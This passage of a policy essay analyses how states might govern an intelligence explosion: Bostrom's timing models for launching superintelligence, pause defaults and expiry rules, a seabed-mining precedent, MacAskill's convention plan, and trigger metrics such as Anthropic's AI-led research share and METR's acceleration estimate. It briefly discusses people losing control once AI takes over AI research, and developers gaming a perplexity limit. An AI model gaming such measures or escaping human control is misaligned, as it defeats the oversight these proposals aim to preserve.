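A requirement for public buy-in has to specify which public. The mathematician Häggström, in *Full speed ahead!*, asks for informed consent from a solid majority of the world's population, since requiring everyone's consent would amount to a ban. But in the previous section's four-state world, the populous state has 76% of the people, so its citizens could form a solid majority even if everyone in the other three states objected. Requiring a majority in every state would prevent this, but it would give the island's 100,000 people a veto.

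So whether the test can be passed depends on definitions that the Statement leaves open. Leaving them open probably helped the Statement attract such different signers, but a convention couldn't vote on it as it stands.

### The cost of waiting

Bostrom's *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* is the most developed case against a long wait. About 62 million people die every year, and he thinks superintelligence could prevent most of these deaths by curing disease and reversing ageing. He compares building it to risky surgery for a condition that will otherwise kill the patient, whereas people often compare it to Russian roulette.

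His simplest model compares launching at once with never launching. People alive today have about 40 years left on average. If everybody had the death rate of a healthy 20-year-old, they would have about 1,400. A launch with probability x of killing everyone raises life expectancy if (1 − x) × 1,400 is more than 40, which holds for any x below about 97%. This limit depends heavily on how much superintelligence would extend lives. If it added only 20 years to each life, the limit would be 33%.

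Bostrom then lets safety research reduce the risk over time. The launch date that gives people the most expected years of life is

t* = (1/r) × ln[p₀(m₀ + r) / (m₀ − m₁)]

where p₀ is the risk today, r is the rate at which research reduces it, and m₀ and m₁ are the yearly death rates before and after a successful launch. Suppose the risk starts at 50% and research removes a tenth of what remains each year. The first year of waiting lowers the risk by five percentage points, while the average person has about a 2.5% chance of dying that year, so the wait is worth it. It stops being worth it after a little over nine years, when the risk is down to 19%. With a starting risk of 20%, the best delay is about eight months, and with 10% there should be none.

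More elaborate versions shift these dates. Delays get longer if people dislike gambling with their lives, and shorter if life after a successful launch would be much better as well as longer. In many versions it is best to move quickly until the technology exists, then pause for between a few months and a few years before deploying it fully. Bostrom says none of this implies a particular policy by itself. But it suggests why delegations could disagree even with identical estimates of the risk. Old, sick and poor people have more to gain from speed and less to lose, while young and comfortable people can more easily wait.

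The most important objection is that the calculation counts only people alive today. Bostrom chose this limit openly, and notes that he found in earlier work that very long delays could be best if future generations count and delay makes extinction less likely. Binder's 2021 model, *A simple model of AGI deployment risk*, weighs the danger from AI against other threats to humanity's survival. Under this model, accepting a risk of a few percent, far below 97%, could be rational for humanity, and people who cared only about their own survival should accept more.

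Häggström adds that the model measures people's years of life instead of what they want. He doubts that many people would accept even a 1% chance of an AI catastrophe in 2030 in exchange for living to 1,000, and he calls Bostrom's silence about consent "shockingly elitist". The need for consent is a strong argument against launching without asking people, but it doesn't settle what they should answer, and people dying of diseases that superintelligence might cure haven't consented to a delay either.

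The value of a pause also depends on the safety research done during it. *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines* (2026) models a pause during which existing AI remains dangerous. If the danger starts at w per month and research reduces it at a rate m, a pause of δ months adds w(1 − e^(−mδ))/m to the total danger. When research cuts the danger by about 5% a month, a year's pause adds as much danger as nine months at the original level, and the knowledge gained makes later development safer. If research achieves nothing, the pause adds the full twelve months of danger and has no benefit. A convention that ordered a halt without paying for safety research could therefore leave the world worse off.

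### How a halt could become permanent

Bostrom also fears that a short moratorium could become what he calls a "de facto permaban". He compares this to a swimmer who keeps putting off getting into cold water. Each time the halt is due to end, leaders think "not today". This could happen even if everyone has consistent preferences. If the people in charge are always fairly young and healthy, each new group will have its own reasons to prefer another few decades of caution.

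The risk that a halt never ends depends on who imposes it. A company that pauses to use its lead for extra safety work has to resume development when a rival catches up. Under a strictly enforced global agreement, no rival can catch up, so nothing forces the halt to end. Bostrom nevertheless sees some promise in a limited deal in which the United States and China suspend large training runs for a fixed period.

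Supporters of a halt can reply that competition now pushes countries so strongly to go ahead that a pause is more likely to be too short than too long, and that a later generation could still lift a ban. Both replies are reasonable, but neither helps the people who would die in the meantime. An expiry date on the ban would help them, and the choice of whether to include one determines what happens when states can't agree.

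### When neither side can win

Suppose 45 of 100 delegations favour proceeding, 35 favour waiting and 20 are undecided. A decision requires a two-thirds majority, or 67 votes. Even with all 20 undecided votes, the side for proceeding would have only 65 and the side for waiting only 55. Neither side can win, so the outcome depends on the default.

The 35 get their way if nobody may proceed without the convention's approval, while the 45 get theirs if companies may proceed unless the convention stops them. The opinions and the voting rule are the same in both cases, so whoever sets the default may have more influence than anyone who votes.

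The default also affects the bargaining, because a side that gets what it wants when talks fail has little reason to compromise. States could choose a default that neither side likes much, such as a strict speed limit, so that both have something to gain from a deal.

An expiry date also sets what happens if delegations can't agree. Suppose there are 100 delegations. If a halt lasts until two-thirds vote to lift it, 34 can keep it going indefinitely. If it expires after a year unless two-thirds vote to renew it, 34 can end it. An expiry date protects against a permanent halt by giving a minority the power to restart development.

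Today's default is to proceed, because no treaty forbids an intelligence explosion. States that want a different default must first negotiate an agreement while this one applies, and a frontier state that prefers the current default can keep it by letting the talks fail.

### The seabed's two-year rule

Governments have already tried setting a deadline with a default outcome if it is missed. The International Seabed Authority, which has 172 member states, controls mining on the ocean floor beyond national jurisdiction, where minerals are the common heritage of humankind under the UN Convention on the Law of the Sea. Under a 1994 agreement, a state that intends to apply for a mining permit can give the Authority's Council two years to finish its mining rules. Nauru, a Pacific island state that sponsors a subsidiary of the Canadian firm The Metals Company, did this in June 2021. According to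 Mining Weekly's *Deep-sea mining authority targets 2025 for regulations*, the Authority had to complete the rules by 9 July 2023 or accept applications under whatever rules existed.

The Council missed the deadline, which had been meant to force a decision. Its members couldn't agree on whether they would have to act on a mining application without environmental rules in place, or how. Many delegates worried about "provisional approval" of mining, according to IISD, a research institute that follows the talks. Nauru (2023) told the Council that missing the deadline directly breached its treaty duty. On 21 July the Council of the International Seabed Authority (2023) declared that commercial mining should not take place without rules. It put off deciding what it would do if an application arrived, and agreed to keep discussing it.

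The rules were still unfinished when the Council met again in July 2026. By then 46 countries wanted a moratorium or a precautionary pause, according to the Earth Negotiations Bulletin's *Summary report, 13–31 July 2026* (2026). In effect, they already had one without winning a vote. The Research Institute for Sustainability's *How to Govern the Deep Ocean?* (2026) reports that the Authority had never authorised any mining, and that companies with exploration contracts were slowing their work, which they blamed on the lack of rules.

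In March 2025 The Metals Company tried another route, announcing that its American subsidiary would apply to mine under a 1980 US law. The United States has never joined the Law of the Sea convention, and on 24 April President Trump signed an order to speed up permits for mining in international waters. The Authority's head, Leticia Carvalho, had warned that unilateral mining would violate international law. The company also kept its claim under the international system. At the end of May 2026 its Nauru subsidiary asked an international tribunal to stop the Authority from cancelling its exploration contract, as Terra Daily's *Deep-sea mining firm TMC sues international regulator* reported.

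By September, a US agency had certified the company's exploration application, the first such certification since Trump took office, and conservation groups had sued over it, according to the Center for Biological Diversity's *Lawsuit Challenges Trump Administration Greenlighting of International Deep-Sea Mining Exploration Permit* (2026). The company said it expected a decision on its licence and mining permit by mid-December, according to Marine Technology News' *The Metals Company Hopes for US Seabed Mining Permit Decision Next Month* (2026).

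If an AI treaty set a deadline without specifying what followed a missed one, states would argue over the default as well as the original question. Even a clear default would bind only the states that joined. The International Seabed Authority could keep mining on hold among its members for decades, but it had little power over the United States, which hasn't joined. An AI convention without one of the two frontier states would be in a worse position. A seabed mine takes years to build and damages one stretch of ocean, while an intelligence explosion could change the balance of power while other states were still objecting.

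### Who has to prove what

If a convention's decision depended on safety, it would have to choose a burden of proof (who must prove the case) and a standard of proof (how strong the case must be). When the evidence is too uncertain for either side to prove its case, the burden of proof decides the outcome, as a default would. Suppose states agree to allow any step with less than a 5% risk of catastrophe, and credible estimates for the next step range from 1% to 15%. The step would be forbidden if developers had to prove that the risk is below 5%, and allowed if objectors had to prove that it is above 5%.

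Seabed negotiators are having a similar argument about the standard. In July 2026, Vanuatu led a discussion of the difference between "best available science" and "sufficient scientific evidence". Governments would decide using whatever is known under the first standard, but under the second they would wait until enough is known, and someone would have to decide how much is enough. Delegates reached no consensus. The year before, they had agreed that the rules should aim to prevent "harmful effects" rather than "serious harm", which gives a mining company more to disprove.

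The 5% limit reflects a judgement about how much worse it is to proceed wrongly than to wait wrongly. If proceeding wrongly is k times as bad, it makes sense to proceed only when the chance of catastrophe is below 1/(1 + k). Someone who thinks it is four times as bad would accept a risk of up to 20%, while someone who thinks it is 99 times as bad would accept up to 1%. Delegations could therefore agree on all the science and still want very different limits.

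Developers could not prove from experience that the risk is low. They would need about 300 launches without a catastrophe to show with 95% confidence that fewer than one launch in a hundred ends in one, and there may be only one launch. They would have to rely on tests beforehand, which may not be precise enough. In one of Bostrom's models, a system with a 10% risk fails each test 10% of the time, and one with a 20% risk fails 20% of the time. If the risk stays the same between tests, the first has a 59% chance of passing five in a row and the second 33%, so passing all five would do little to distinguish them. A system with an 80% risk would almost never pass all five. Such tests could support a rule against obviously dangerous systems, but not a rule limiting risk to 5%.

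### Which decisions states can undo

A convention could require less proof for steps it can reverse. For example, it could order a three-month pause on modest evidence of danger, but demand much stronger evidence of safety before letting AI take over most AI research.

| Decision | What states could do later | What they could not recover |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Pause for a fixed term | Let it lapse | Lives that faster medical progress would have saved |
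| Prohibit without term | Repeal it, if enough states agree | The same, over a longer period |
| Allow one further step | Refuse the next one | Secrecy, if the new model or its methods leak |
| Let AI take over AI research | Order a halt, if people still have control | Control, once people have lost it |

Even a pause isn't perfectly reversible. Bostrom points out that chips and algorithms could keep improving during a pause, making AI progress more sudden and more dangerous once it ended. A pause that comes too early could also seem pointless afterwards and make people less willing to accept another. These are reasons to time a pause carefully and to cover research on chips and algorithms as well as training. But a mistaken launch would still be worse than a mistaken pause, because after a mistaken pause there would still be a convention able to correct it.

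## When to convene states and how the meeting would run

A convention can correct a mistake only if it meets while states can still undo it. Most governments will see nothing to negotiate about if they meet too early, but if they wait too long, one country may already be strong enough to ignore the rest.

In January 2026 the research group Forethought published a note by MacAskill, *A global convention to govern the intelligence explosion*, which sets out when to hold the convention and what it would do. MacAskill calls the note work in progress and doesn't currently plan to take the research further.

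### MacAskill's plan

Under the plan, states would convene once a panel of leading experts decided that the intelligence explosion had begun. Experts would agree on benchmarks in advance, which could include tests of AI ability, levels of investment in AI and economic statistics. The panel would use these only as guidelines.

MacAskill wants the trigger to come before AI poses a serious risk of taking over, and before any country is far more powerful than the others. Other countries should still be able to make credible threats, such as stealing a model's weights (the numbers that make up a trained model), withholding essential equipment or even retaliating with nuclear weapons. But he also wants the trigger to come late enough that politicians can see an intelligence explosion approaching and AI can help delegates deliberate. No date would meet both conditions if AI became a useful adviser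 to diplomats only after it had become dangerous.

The United States would promise in advance to pause frontier AI development for one month once the trigger occurred, and would host the convention during that month. Other countries could send delegates if they verifiably paused their own frontier development and refrained from aggression such as stealing weights. Most countries would lose nothing by meeting these terms because they have no frontier AI development to pause, though China would lose a month of work.

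The delegates would draft a series of treaties. MacAskill's list covers limits on further AI development, spending on AI safety, and who may have superintelligence and with what safeguards. It also covers newly valuable resources on Earth and in space, new weapons of mass destruction, and the rights of AI systems. Other items are ways to protect democracy once machines can replace soldiers and police, and ways for people to keep economic power once machines can do their jobs. The last item covers issues nobody has foreseen. He prefers one convention to several because these issues will arise at about the same time and affect each other. For example, a limit on energy use would also slow AI.

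Ten topics in about thirty days would leave about three days for each. MacAskill cites the agreement that founded the World Trade Organization as evidence that specific treaties can succeed where grand schemes fail, but the talks that produced it lasted more than seven years. He expects governments to do most of the drafting beforehand, as often happens with a new country's constitution. They would then use the month to settle the points still in dispute.

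MacAskill expects other countries to provide input at the meeting, with the United States "calling the shots". He compares this to the founding of the United Nations, whose charter the United States wrote almost entirely. He is open to giving other countries more power, but thinks that would be much less politically feasible.

### Whether the United States would keep its promise

A country that could gain overwhelming power by carrying on has a reason not to stop. MacAskill replies that promising to stop would make rivals less likely to steal American models, interrupt the supply of chips or attack first. He also expects political leaders to be uneasy about an intelligence explosion, because they could lose their positions, and to act partly on their ideals.

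The argument about rivals is the strongest of these because it identifies something the United States would get in return for the pause. But it works only if rivals expect to gain from the convention. Letting the United States keep the final say as host makes the plan acceptable to the US government, but it also leaves rivals such as China with less to gain.

Some evidence suggests that front-runners can want a pause. The Decoder quotes Anthropic as saying it would be good for the world to have the option of slowing or temporarily pausing frontier AI. OpenAI says it will advocate international approaches to deciding when and how development should slow or stop. But neither company can commit the US government, which would have to keep its promise when it was most tempted to break it.

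MacAskill suggests that AI researchers could press the United States to keep to the plan by forming a union whose members would otherwise stop work at the trigger. This would have been a serious threat when people did all the research, but it weakens as AI takes over their work, and AI may be doing much of it by the time the trigger comes.

The pause could also use up too much of the American lead. If a rival ignores a one-month pause, a six-month lead shrinks to five months, but a two-month lead is halved. MacAskill thinks the lead will probably be longer than a month, but concedes that the plan might fail if it is only a few months. His attendance rule helps preserve the lead, because a rival that wants to attend must pause too, but the United States has to be able to check that the rival has stopped.

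Even if every country pauses and signs, the agreements may become unenforceable, because nobody could hold the United States to a treaty once it had superintelligence. MacAskill answers that the United States might comply anyway, and that delegates could build in guarantees, such as an agreement that all further AI development would take place in an international collaboration. Only such a guarantee would give other countries any security, and it would require the United States to share control of its most valuable technology after a month of talks. Delegates would have to settle the guarantee first, because the treaties on space, weapons and everything else depend on it.

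### Anthropic's 26%

MacAskill doesn't say which benchmarks the panel should use or where to set them. Three AI companies have since published figures that the panel could use. A trigger can fail by going off when no explosion is under way, or only after one is well advanced.

Anthropic estimates that its model Claude led 26% of the company's AI research and development work in August 2026, up from under 1% in February. The company published the figure in *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs*, along with data on how it oversees its AI agents and divides its compute.

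*Anthropic：Claude已主导26%内部AI研发工作* (2026), from the Chinese technology site IT之家, reports that Claude leads 26% of Anthropic's internal AI research and development. To measure this, Anthropic drew about 15,000 tasks from its internal records for July and sorted them into a tree of 542 categories. Claude studied how much AI contributed to each kind of task, and a separate copy of Claude rated that contribution on a scale from no AI involvement to full autonomy. AI leads a task when it does most of the work from a general instruction and a person only supervises. None of the work was fully autonomous, but AI was at least a collaborator in over 90% of it.

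This is the published figure closest to the definition of an intelligence explosion as a period in which AI does most AI research. A trigger at 50% would be easy to explain. But Anthropic chooses the tasks and its own model does the rating. Outsiders can't yet check the result, although Anthropic plans to give independent evaluators the same kind of access as its internal risk teams.

The share of research tasks that AI leads can also differ from its share of progress. A 50% trigger would give a false alarm if AI led 60% of tasks but these were mostly routine, and it would come late if AI led only 20% but these included finding better training methods. The share of tasks can also rise quickly. *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (Mowshowitz, 2026) quotes Benjamin Todd's extrapolation that Claude will lead Anthropic's research by the middle of 2027 and could come close to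 automating it fully by the end of the year. On that path, states would have about six months between a 50% trigger and near-full automation.

### Has progress doubled?

A trigger could instead be based on how fast AI is improving, and Anthropic's safety policy already includes one. Cotra (2026) explains in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* that, to meet the threshold, progress must be twice as fast as the fastest rate the company sustained before AI contributed much to research, and the cause must plausibly be AI rather than, say, more chips.

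METR found that Anthropic's models were improving nearly twice as fast on well-defined tasks. It based this on 11 weeks with the company's records, between August and October 2026, and interviews with about 15 employees. According to Lorica's *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (2026), METR tentatively attributed about 80% of the current acceleration to AI and was confident that faster growth in training compute did not explain it.

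This is by far the best outside check on any of these measures, but it left unclear whether progress had doubled. METR's main calculation, which used an index combining many benchmarks, put progress at 1.9 times the old rate. The estimate ranged from 1.1 to 2.9 depending on assumptions about how hard the benchmark tasks are, and METR found that most of the alternatives fitted the data about equally well (Brinsa, 2026, *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted*). Including other companies' models lowered the figure to 1.4. If the threshold is 2, these choices determine whether there is an alarm.

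The size of the speed-up also depends on when the analyst assumes it began. *Over Eight Months of Progress in Two* looks at Anthropic's earlier estimates on the same kind of index. If the faster trend starts with the model Opus 4.5, the rate of progress rose from 15.5 to 28.8 points a year, a factor of 1.86. If it starts with the next model, Opus 4.6, the rate rose from 15.7 to 67.4 points a year, a factor of 4.28.

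Other governments would also have to take much of the evidence on trust. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* says that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative, on the grounds that it could help other developers go faster. That is a reasonable commercial concern, but a Chinese delegate could hardly be expected to stop Chinese research because of a report whose main evidence is redacted.

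Anthropic's case shows how an alarm can come late. In August the company said publicly that AI was speeding up its research significantly, "but not yet by a factor of 2". By Brinsa's account, the private version of the report added that the true figure might plausibly exceed 2. On 5 November, METR published its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), which judged it plausible that the models Anthropic had on 15 July, 16 weeks earlier, had already crossed the company's early-warning threshold. METR agreed with Anthropic that these models posed little risk of catastrophe. That same week, Anthropic told investors that it "may imminently meet" its threshold for dramatic acceleration. Cotra, who works at METR but had no part in the review, thought Anthropic had already met it.

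Part of the delay comes from watching only released models. Mowshowitz points out that a single jump can explain the data from Anthropic's released models alone. The steadier acceleration appears once you include models that only the company's staff can use.

A speed measure can give false alarms too. Epoch AI, a research group that maintains a public index of AI capabilities, found that progress on the index sped up by 90% in April 2024. This roughly coincided with the arrival of reasoning models, which work through a problem step by step before answering. AI was doing very little AI research at the time, but a trigger set at a doubling in the index's rate of progress would nearly have gone off. The second half of Anthropic's test, which concerns the cause of the speedup, guards against this but requires much more evidence.

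### Why faster staff are a poor signal

Asking researchers how much faster AI makes them would be simpler, but their answers may overstate how much AI speeds up progress. In informal polls in October, Anthropic's staff said the best internal model made them about 12 times faster on average, but METR found that the company's models were improving only about twice as fast.

Cotra shows how both could be true. AI improves through more training compute and better algorithms. If compute keeps growing at its old rate, algorithms have to improve perhaps 2.5 to 3 times as fast for overall progress to double. Improving algorithms takes both researchers' time and chips for experiments. If the two matter equally, the rate of improvement grows with the square root of researchers' speed, so tripling it requires researchers to work nine times as fast. Easy ideas also run out sooner when everyone works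 faster, and Cotra roughly estimates that doubling overall progress would now require researchers to work about ten times as fast.

Others have estimated the threshold differently. Earlier in the year, Anthropic estimated that doubling overall progress would take a productivity gain about ten times larger than the one it had observed. Redwood Research's *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive* disputes this and guesses that researchers would need to be only about five times as fast. If staff had reported a fourfold gain, they would have been far from the threshold by Anthropic's estimate but close to it by Redwood's. A panel that relied on staff surveys would have to resolve this dispute before it could interpret the results.

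### Google DeepMind's index and code changes

Google DeepMind, by contrast, reported in October 2026 that its AI progress had not sped up significantly, according to Decrypt's *Google Says AI Isn't Building Itself Yet*. Its internal capability index had risen at a steady rate, and the one model that scored above the trend did so because of more compute and organisational investment. AI wrote most of the company's production code, but about 88% of code changes still needed a person to steer or contribute.

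Google DeepMind produced both figures, and outsiders can't recalculate the index because it uses internal data. The index measures results, so it would detect an explosion only after the results appeared. By itself, it also can't show whether a gain came from an improvement AI found or from using more chips.

The 88% figure is hard to interpret. It counts a change that an engineer designed from scratch the same as one that an engineer only slightly steered. If people kept steering every change while AI did more and more of the work within each one, the figure could stay at 88% throughout an intelligence explosion. It could also fall for harmless reasons, for instance if AI took over thousands of small routine fixes.

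At Google DeepMind, people had no part in about 12% of code changes, and at Anthropic, AI led 26% of research tasks under supervision. These figures measure different things, so comparing them reveals little about which company has automated more. A treaty that used a single percentage would need a single definition, applied by the same auditors everywhere.

In late November, Google DeepMind's chief, Koray Kavukcuoglu, called recursive self-improvement a major factor in the lab's growing capabilities (The News International, *Google DeepMind chief credits AI betterment for faster Gemini releases*, 2026). AI's contribution may have grown quickly in the few weeks after the October report, or he may have been using the term loosely. Either way, a panel that had relied on that report would have had to reopen the question almost immediately.

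### Perplexity as an alarm

OpenAI's measure, perplexity, would track models themselves rather than the work that produced them. *Perplexity and Intelligence* (Pachocki, 2026) gives the company's scores for its own models and argues that developers should use the measure to set common limits. The scores are logarithms of perplexity, so lower is still better. They fall from about 0.99 for GPT-3.5 to under 0.8 for the newest models, according to *OpenAI's chief scientist calls for industry-wide limits on AI models* (Stanciuc, 2026). Pachocki expects further transformative abilities at scores between about 0.7 and 0.68 but can't predict what they will be.

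A numerical limit would let states act without waiting for experts to argue about causes. But a perplexity score can stay nearly the same while AI improves. Mowshowitz observes in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* (2026), on the blog Don't Worry About the Vase, that OpenAI's score barely moved between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, almost three years apart. The models became far more capable in that time, but a perplexity limit would have given no warning because the gains came from later stages of training, which perplexity doesn't measure.

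The score also depends on how a model's developer splits text into tokens, the fragments that models read, and developers do this differently. Suppose two models predict the same passage equally well, with a total error of 1,000 each. A model that splits the passage into 1,250 tokens scores 0.8, and one that splits it into 1,500 scores 0.67. The second has passed Pachocki's window, while the first is far from it. Davidmanheim (2026), in *OpenAI proposes "common limits" for training, but*, points out that Anthropic uses many more tokens per word than OpenAI, so an unadjusted limit would hit Anthropic first. OpenAI staff replied that adjusting for this is easy. They are probably right, since one could divide the error by the number of letters instead, but the rule would have to include this adjustment.

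Zach Stein-Perlman, commenting on Davidmanheim's post, thinks a developer could cheat by worsening its score while barely harming the abilities it cares about. Davidmanheim agrees that deliberate sabotage would be easy, but thinks most other measures are easier to game. Outsiders could catch some cheating if they ran the test themselves on text the developer had never seen. For now, OpenAI runs the test, on what it admits is a small amount of text.

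| Measure | Who measures it | Can outsiders check it? | How it could give a false alarm | How it could give a late alarm |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Share of research that AI leads | Anthropic, using Claude | Not yet, but Anthropic plans to admit evaluators | AI leads many routine tasks | AI leads the few tasks that matter most |
| Speed of progress | Anthropic, with a review by METR | In part, because Anthropic redacted key evidence | A new training method speeds things up without AI's help | Evaluators take months to reach a judgement |
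| Capability index | Google DeepMind | No | More chips raise the score | The index rises only after AI has sped up the research |
| Code changes that need a person | Google DeepMind | No | AI takes over small fixes | People keep steering work that AI mostly does |
| Perplexity | Each developer | Only with access to the model and fresh text | Models divide text differently | Gains come from later training |

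None of these measures would be a safe trigger on its own. Combining them would be better, as MacAskill's panel implies, but a panel also takes time.

### Nine weeks before the meeting opens

MacAskill acknowledges that a very fast explosion could be well advanced before delegates arrive. He thinks one lasting only days or weeks is very unlikely, and expects the process to ramp up over months or a few years. If it is slower than that, he sees little harm in having called a convention. But even at the speed he expects, ordinary delays would be a serious problem.

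Suppose it takes three weeks to notice that a measure has crossed its threshold, two for the panel to confirm it, and four for delegates to assemble. If the pause begins only when the delegates assemble, AI companies continue their research for nine weeks after the crossing. If research is by then four times as fast as before, they make as much progress in those nine weeks as they used to make in 36, so governments would have prepared their positions for AI that was, in effect, eight months out of date.

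MacAskill's suggested remedy is to agree on the pause beforehand so that it starts as soon as AI crosses the threshold. Someone would have to notice the crossing first, so an automatic pause would start after three weeks and limit progress to 12 weeks' worth. A one-month pause would then be too short, because it would end in week seven, two weeks before the meeting opened. To cover the panel's work, travel and the talks, the pause would have to last ten weeks, and the United States would need a lead of well over ten weeks if a rival refused to join.

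Preparation can shorten this. If governments appointed their delegates in advance and the delegates travelled while the panel was still working, the talks could open two weeks into the pause and finish after six.

| When the pause starts | Weeks of research before the pause | Progress at the former pace, if research is four times as fast | Length of pause needed |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| When delegates assemble | 9 | 36 weeks | 4 weeks |
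| When the panel confirms the trigger | 5 | 20 weeks | 8 weeks |
| Automatically, when someone notices | 3 | 12 weeks | 10 weeks |
| Automatically, with delegates ready to travel | 3 | 12 weeks | 6 weeks |

An automatic pause would also change the panel's job from deciding whether to start a pause to deciding whether to end one. A false alarm would then delay research by two weeks, whereas waiting for the panel would allow eight weeks of unwanted progress whenever the alarm was real. If a week of unwanted progress is as bad as a week of needless delay, the automatic pause is better as long as more than one alarm in five is real. However, repeated false alarms would also make governments less willing to obey the next one.

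Two weeks is optimistic for the panel. METR needed 11 weeks, with what it called unprecedented access to one company. In 2026, the alarm about Anthropic's July models came after 16 weeks, and delegates would have needed another four to assemble. Even if AI progress had only doubled in speed, as METR estimated, those 20 weeks would have brought as much progress as 40 weeks did before. To finish in two weeks, a panel would already need to be working inside the companies, reading the same data as their staff and knowing what normal progress looks like.

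An automatic trigger also needs a measure that nobody can dispute, and the measures that are hardest to dispute are the least informative. A pause could start the day a perplexity score came in, but perplexity misses much of what makes models capable. Whether AI has doubled the pace of research is much closer to what states want to know, but evaluators took three months to answer that question. One solution would be to start a short pause based on a crude measure and let the panel decide whether to extend it using better evidence that takes longer to gather.

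### Making the rules now

Governments could also start writing rules now instead of waiting for the trigger. MacAskill considers this the most compelling major alternative to his plan. Even fairly minimal rules could reduce the incentive to race or to steal models. Governments would not risk missing the trigger or have to convene in a hurry, and they would not have to rely on a front-runner to keep an earlier promise when it is most tempted to break it.

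MacAskill replies that waiting brings better information, AI help with deliberation, and many more people who take the problem seriously. He also thinks that a scheduled convention would encourage early rules, because think tanks and governments would have a date to prepare for. But it could just as easily give politicians an excuse to postpone hard questions.

Whether to wait or act early seems to depend on the issue. Waiting makes sense when people don't yet know enough to write good rules. Nobody can write good rules today for a weapon that hasn't been invented, and rules on the rights of AI systems may look foolish once researchers understand those systems better. But if the obstacle is self-interest, it makes sense to act early. States have a reason to agree to share the resources of space while they don't know who will win, but a state that knows it is about to win has much less reason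 to agree. MacAskill's earlier paper with Moorhouse made the same point about agreements to share power.

States need to agree on the procedure as part of the early rules, before any alarm. They need to settle what counts as an alarm, how long the pause lasts, who sits on the panel and what happens if the talks fail. If they leave these questions to the convention, delegates could spend the month arguing about whether they should be meeting.

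### If the explosion never comes

A reader of MacAskill's note objects that it doesn't discuss what happens if there is no intelligence explosion. Everyone might wait for an explosion that never happens and neglect dangers that build up gradually. Or a benchmark for an explosion might be met when progress plainly isn't exploding. The reader adds that many people would see the treaty as a waste of time, since most people, including world leaders, don't regard an explosion as inevitable.

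The doubling that METR reported makes an explosion harder to dismiss, but it doesn't refute the objection. METR's evidence is strongest for tasks with clear answers, and progress at twice the old speed could level off. A trigger at "twice as fast" might therefore bring 190 delegations together to discuss an acceleration that soon ends. MacAskill's reply to a related worry partly addresses this problem: the convention would add to earlier AI treaties, not replace them, so governments need not neglect ordinary dangers while they wait.

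The same reader notes that doubt has an advantage, because countries may promise more if they think they will never have to keep their promises. This could help get signatures, but a government that signed because it expected nothing to happen would probably look for a way out when something did. An automatic pause would at least leave it less time to find one.

States could reduce the risk of waiting for a trigger that is never met by also setting a date to meet. Parties to the Non-Proliferation Treaty, which limits the spread of nuclear weapons, normally hold a review conference every five years, whether or not there has been a crisis. AI changes much faster, so a yearly meeting would suit it better. Delegates could use it to deal with gradual dangers, replace measures that companies had learned to game, and adjust the threshold if it turned out to be too high or too low.

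## Which body decides and how votes are counted

A yearly meeting could change a threshold or extend a pause only if some body had the power to decide. States could give that power to the UN Security Council, the UN General Assembly, or the G20 group of large economies. They could also start with a coalition that others join later, or create a new institution.

| Body | Members | Legal force | Speed | Who can block a decision |
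| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Security Council | 15 states, 5 of them permanent | Can bind every UN member | Can meet within hours | Any permanent member, or any seven members together |
| General Assembly | 193 states | Recommends | Emergency session within a day, but treaties take years | More than a third of those voting, on important questions |
| G20 | 19 countries, the European Union and the African Union | None | One summit a year | In practice, any member |
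| Open coalition | Whoever joins | Binds members, if they sign a treaty | Faster, with fewer parties | Depends on its rules, but outsiders can ignore it |
| New institution | Whoever ratifies its treaty | Binds members | Usually years | Depends on its rules |

The only body that could legally bind every country is also one where the United States and China can each block anything.

### The Security Council meeting

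The UN Charter requires all member states to carry out the Security Council's decisions. The Council has made general rules before, as in 2004, when Resolution 1540 required every state to keep nuclear, chemical and biological weapons away from terrorists and other non-state groups. If the Council found that an intelligence explosion threatened international peace, it could probably order every country to pause. The order would need nine votes and no veto from the United States, China, Russia, Britain or France.

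On 23 September 2026 the Council held a high-level meeting on AI and international security. Yoshua Bengio, a leading AI scientist who co-chairs the UN's scientific panel on AI, warned of catastrophic misuse, concentration of power and loss of control, according to Xinhua's *UN meeting calls for stronger governance, global cooperation on frontier AI* (2026). He asked for a common way to define and report AI incidents. Amodei wanted to start with narrow agreements that every country could support, such as a ban on using AI to develop biological weapons. He also proposed systems that would let states assess what frontier models can do. These are sensible first steps, but states could take all of them without deciding whether to go ahead with an intelligence explosion.

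The United States rejected international controls on AI, while China called for shared global governance, according to The News International's *UN security council hears AI warning from tech leaders* (2026). China risked little by taking this position, since the Security Council wasn't voting on a limit for Chinese companies. The American position is better evidence of how a country would vote, because a government that rejects international controls would almost certainly veto a pause.

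President Trump had been blunter the day before, telling the General Assembly that the United States "totally rejects any attempt to construct a globalist scheme" to control AI. He also compared warnings about AI to warnings about climate change, as Borenstein reported in *Is it 'killer robots' or 'super intelligence'?* (2026). But his government has discussed AI directly with China, so he may object more to global bodies than to agreements between countries.

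### What the General Assembly could do

No country has a veto in the General Assembly. Each of the 193 members has one vote, and decisions on important questions, such as peace and security, need two-thirds of those voting. But on such questions the Assembly can only make recommendations, so the United States can refuse if the Assembly asks it to pause.

The Assembly can also start negotiations on a treaty, the route Jerome Glenn favours. Glenn directs the Millennium Project, a network of researchers who study the future. In 2025 he chaired an expert panel on artificial general intelligence (AGI) for the Council of Presidents of the General Assembly, a group of the Assembly's former presidents. AGI is roughly AI that can match people at most mental work. The panel urged the Assembly to hold a special session on AGI and consider four proposals there: an observatory to give early warning, an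 international system for certifying that AGI is safe, a UN framework convention, and a study of whether to create a UN agency for AGI.

A special session would at least make governments prepare. *The biggest blockages to successful governance of advanced AI* (dw2, 2025), a friendly review of Glenn's book on the subject, says delegates could start before the Assembly's annual debate by asking its president to name AGI as a topic. Every government would then have to consult its own experts, because no diplomat wants to look uninformed. That seems right, but governments can prepare positions and still disagree. By September 2026 many leaders had come to the Assembly with a position on AI, and the United States was opposed.

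Treaties that start in the Assembly are also slow. The Assembly launched talks on a climate convention in December 1990. States adopted the text in May 1992, which was quick for a treaty of that scope, and it took effect in March 1994. The Kyoto Protocol, the first protocol with binding emissions targets, took effect only in 2005, and the United States never ratified it.

### The 2005 vote on human cloning

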